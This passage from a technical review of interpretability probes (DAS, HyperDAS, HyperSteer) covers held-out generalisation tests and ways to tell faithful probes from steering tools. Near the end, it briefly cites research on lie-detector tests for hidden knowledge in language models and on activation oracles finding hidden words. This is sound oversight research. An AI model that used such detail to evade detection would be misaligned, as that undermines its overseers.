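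In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using either the main direction of variation or the direction it had originally learned, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task in Qwen showed such dependence. The low rate for standard methods is fairly good evidence against conspicuous hidden pathways on these tasks, but little evidence against subtler ones, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes in which every neuron stayed within its natural range.

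## Testing on concepts, entities and prompts held out of training

A probe can satisfy limits on its edits and still have memorised its training examples. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out material, but how much this proves depends on what they held out. For a probe that finds a city's country, a test can introduce something new at four levels:

| What is new | Example | What the probe can't have memorised |
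|---|---|---|
| The pair of inputs | Training paired Paris with Vienna and Osaka with Lima, and the test pairs Paris with Lima | An answer for each pair |
| The prompt | Training used "Vienna is in", and the test uses "People in Vienna live in the country of" | An answer for each prompt |
| The entity | A city absent from training | A list of cities and their countries |
| The concept | "The continent of a city", when training covered only other attributes | A separate edit for each concept |

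A probe that has memorised the country for each of 1,000 training prompts can handle all 999,000 ordered pairs of them, so testing on new pairs doesn't rule out memorisation. Testing on new prompts rules out a table of prompts, but a memorised list of cities would still work. Testing on new cities rules out that list too, but most of those cities lie in countries the probe has already seen, so it may still have a stored edit for each country.

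Most intervention-trained probes cannot be tested on new concepts. DAS learns one subspace per concept, so it has none for a concept absent from training. A hypernetwork receives the concept as text, so it can be tested on new concepts, though it may fail on them.

### Familiar entities in RAVEL and HyperDAS

RAVEL tests two of these levels separately. In the scores given near the start, multi-task DAS did 5.5 points worse on new entities than on new prompt templates. The new entities don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because replacing the whole activation, which involves no training, scored slightly better on them than on the new templates. So multi-task DAS had probably fitted its subspaces partly to the entities it trained on. Its lead over plain DAS was 8.3 points on new templates and 3.6 on new entities, so more than half of the lead depended on familiar entities.

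Sun and colleagues report that the training and test sets for HyperDAS share no prompts. They make no such claim about the entities, and their counts imply a large overlap. Each set contains 928 Nobel laureates, but only about a thousand people have won a Nobel Prize, so at least 850 or so must be in both. The other categories also have similar numbers in the training and test sets, with 3,552 and 3,374 cities, 986 and 984 verbs, and 563 physical objects in each.

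The HyperDAS scores therefore don't rule out a memorised list. With six attributes for each of 3,552 cities, the list would have about 21,000 entries, few enough for a hypernetwork with eight blocks the size of Llama's to memorise. HyperDAS probably doesn't rely mainly on such a list, since starting from a copy of Llama did not help it. Dividing the cities between training and testing, as RAVEL does, would test this more directly.

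The attributes are also the same in training and testing. The model for cities receives descriptions of only six attributes, and the model for verbs receives descriptions of only two, so the hypernetwork could treat each description as an arbitrary label. Sun and colleagues report no test on an attribute absent from training, even for the single model that covers all entity types.

A test on a held-out attribute would be hard to interpret with so few attributes. HyperDAS might succeed on longitude just by reusing its edit for latitude, because its vectors for the two are very similar. If it failed on time zone, the reason might be that five other attributes are too few to learn from.

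### New names in an untrained model

A test on new entities changed one result about flexible alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues had almost perfectly aligned Pythia models with random weights to an algorithm that picks the name appearing only once. Their training and test data shared no sentences but could share names.

They then repeated the experiment at layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter model, with entirely different names for training and testing. In the model with random weights, even the RevNet, their most flexible map, no longer found an alignment. In the fully trained model, the RevNet still aligned perfectly and an orthogonal map did reasonably well. In their discussion, they say the learned map generally fails on new names, but their detailed results show this failure only in the model with random weights.

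This makes sense if the RevNet had been doing the task itself. A model with random weights has not learned to mark which name is repeated, so the map must recognise the names and compare them, and it learns to do this only for names in its training data. A trained model can compute a signal for the repeated name that is much the same for Juana and Kristi as for any other pair, so a map that finds this signal doesn't have to identify the names.

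Testing on new names therefore distinguished two cases that looked the same with familiar names. It would be useful to run the same test on the trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. These models never learned the task, but RevNets could still be aligned with them. Unlike a random network, they have learned a lot about names and sentences, and a map might use that knowledge to produce the right answers on new names too.

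Some false features also generalise to examples held out of training, including Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2 and the sentiment edit in *Parasite Features*. Neither probe needed to memorise words, because the pairs of directions they combined also work for new words.

### A steering tool that generalises to new concepts

HyperSteer gives good reason to doubt that passing a test on new concepts is strong evidence that a probe reads the model. It passes such a test, although its designers built it only for steering.

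Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on up to about 16,000 steering instructions from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, with 72 ordinary prompts for each instruction. They then tested it on 500 of the training instructions, paired with new prompts, and on 500 instructions held out of training. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were following the prompt, following the steering instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

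Several methods in the table need separate training or data for each instruction, so they have no score on unseen instructions. ReFT-r1, the best earlier steering method on AxBench, learns a single direction per instruction.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
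| LoReFT | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | – | 0.602 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with the prompt's text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

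In both models, HyperSteer with access to activations did better on unseen instructions than ReFT-r1 did on instructions it had trained on. HyperSteer's score still fell on the unseen instructions, by 18% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. The drop doesn't seem to come from harder instructions, because putting the instruction in the prompt worked slightly better on the unseen set.

Sun and colleagues varied the number of training concepts from 10 to about 16,000 and found that the score on unseen instructions rose by roughly the same amount each time the number was multiplied by a given factor. A version of HyperDAS trained on five city attributes would be below the bottom of this range, so its failure on a sixth would be weak evidence about whether its edits for the other five are faithful.

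A larger hypernetwork also generalised better. In a small test with Gemma-2-2B, going from 2 blocks to 20 raised the score on unseen instructions from 0.549 to 0.623, but the score on seen ones only from 0.707 to 0.733. This conflicts with limits on a probe's capacity, because researchers who choose a probe by its score on new concepts may end up with the most powerful one, which is also the most able to steer the model.

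However, the unseen instructions may not be very new. All the AxBench instructions come from labels for sparse autoencoder features, and Sun and colleagues note that the prompts in their evaluation are semantically very similar. An unseen instruction to write in one programming language may closely resemble a seen instruction about another.

The labels describe features that autoencoders found in Gemma's own activations, so Gemma probably represents many of these concepts. Some of HyperSteer's vectors may therefore lie close to the directions that Gemma uses, but HyperSteer's training does not reward this closeness.

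In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 23 methods, including HyperSteer, on the same two sizes of Gemma. They measured how clearly the text expressed the intended concept and, separately, side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. This result is less favourable to steering than HyperSteer's AxBench score of 1.091 on seen instructions, which is slightly higher than prompting's, but that score covers only a few of these side effects.

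Yang and colleagues also tested generalisation, using new languages instead of new concepts. They compared the improvement from steering on English prompts with the average improvement on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts:

retention = average improvement in the other languages / improvement in English

If steering raised the score by 0.5 in English and by an average of 0.4 in the other languages, retention would be 0.8. Across methods, the intended concept was often just as strong in the new languages, but side effects tended to grow, and answers became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

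Steering can work on new prompts, new languages and new concepts. Good results on any of these show that a probe has learned something general, but that may be a general way to steer. Side effects could be more informative. If a probe's Cause score stays high on a new concept while its Iso score falls, the probe has probably learned to produce the answer without isolating the concept. A high Iso score would be less conclusive, because a precise steering edit could also achieve it.

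### Testing with concepts the model lacks

A better test would include concepts that the target model is known to lack. A faithful probe should fail on these because there is nothing to detect, while a probe that steers the model may succeed. This test uses a probe that is already trained, so it differs from retraining a probe on arbitrary labels, which measures what training can achieve.

A model can lack a concept because it never learned the relevant facts. Suppose a researcher invents an official colour for each of 500 cities and fine-tunes one copy of Llama on these facts, but not a second copy. They train a probe for the colours on the first copy, then apply it to the second. If swapping Paris into Vienna still makes the second copy name the colour of Paris, the probe must have supplied that colour from its own weights. With five equally common colours, a faithful probe should score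 about 20% on the second copy, the same as guessing.

Fine-tuning also changes activations in general, and a probe might fail on the untaught copy for that reason alone. Training the probe on a real attribute as well, such as the country, helps check for this. If the probe transfers to held-out cases for the country in both copies, but for the colour only in the taught copy, that would be fairly good evidence that the colours came from the target model.

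*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) studies verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations in words. A verbaliser can answer questions about the world from what it learned in its own training, without reading anything from the target model. The paper therefore fine-tunes the target on new facts that the verbaliser hasn't learned, and finds that verbalisers may not answer correctly unless the input text alone is enough to answer the question. In other tests, predictions from a reconstruction of the input text did about as well as verbalisation, which suggests that those tests mostly measured how well the activations preserve the input.

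Testing on invented facts can reveal a probe that supplies its own knowledge, but it doesn't rule out steering by a probe that reads the right information from the target model. In the taught copy of Llama, a hypernetwork could read the colour of Paris from the activations, then add a vector that makes Llama output "green" through a mechanism Llama never uses itself. The probe would pass the test without finding how Llama retrieves the colour.

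Catching this requires a concept whose parts the model has but doesn't connect. *Parasite Features* gives a good example, a made-up rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. The alignment map succeeded on this rule even though a faithful probe should have failed.

That map had trained on the false rule itself. A harder test for a hypernetwork would keep the rule out of training. The researcher could train the hypernetwork on real grammatical rules, such as those linking a subject's number to its verb and its gender to its pronoun, and describe the false rule only in the test. If the hypernetwork then makes the verb plural, it is carrying out the description whether or not the model follows that rule.

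This test needs two comparisons. The first tries the probe on a real rule that is also absent from training, because a probe that fails on every new rule would otherwise appear faithful. The second gives a tool like HyperSteer the instruction to use plural verbs after feminine subjects. If that also fails, the model may be too difficult to steer in this way, and the probe's failure on the false rule would be weak evidence that it is faithful. HyperSteer needed so much data that a few dozen rules would probably not be enough to train the hypernetwork.

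The comparison with a real rule matters because a probe can fail simply from inadequate training. Sutter and colleagues repeated their alignment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia trained from different random seeds. In one that had learned the task, they couldn't find an alignment even with a RevNet, and they suspected they hadn't trained the map well enough. With an untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have wrongly concluded that no such map could be learned.

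*Parasite Features* also describes a thought experiment in which a connection is certain to be missing. A language model gets one extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing weights. The neuron affects nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the original on every input. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with a direction that controls verbs. One could also run this as a test. If adding the neuron raises a probe's score, the increase must come from steering.

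### Establishing that a model lacks a concept

For ordinary concepts, researchers cannot add or withhold the knowledge so neatly, and a model's answers are a poor guide to what it lacks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a model that answered "yes" in all 1,703 trials, including 503 decoys, so its answers gave no information about which items were valid. A linear probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid items, with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of structure absent from the probe's training. Text-only baselines reached at most 0.759. Someone who relied on the answers would have chosen this as a concept the model lacks, and would then have wrongly treated the probe's success as evidence against the probe.

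The paper reserves the term "absence" for cases where the model's answers reveal little information about the concept and a linear probe finds little at any layer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between knowledge a model hides and knowledge it never had. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, a form of lie detection, by comparing the model's internal activations in response to possible answers. The method works on models that have not been trained to evade it.

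A failed reading still doesn't prove that the information is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The target models, versions of Qwen3-8B, each had a hidden word, such as "moon" or "leaf". Some fine-tuned oracles failed to name the word even though a simple probe could still find it inside the oracle.

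These methods also only detect information, so they would correctly show that Pythia represents gender but couldn't establish whether it uses gender to choose verbs. To show that it doesn't, a researcher has to compare the model's ordinary behaviour on matched inputs, such as "the man" and "the woman", and check that the verb stays the same.

*Parasite Features* tests a probe that learns from its own edits, unlike these four studies of reading and verbalising. It comes closest to the test described here, but it trained its maps directly on the connections they were supposed to identify as missing.
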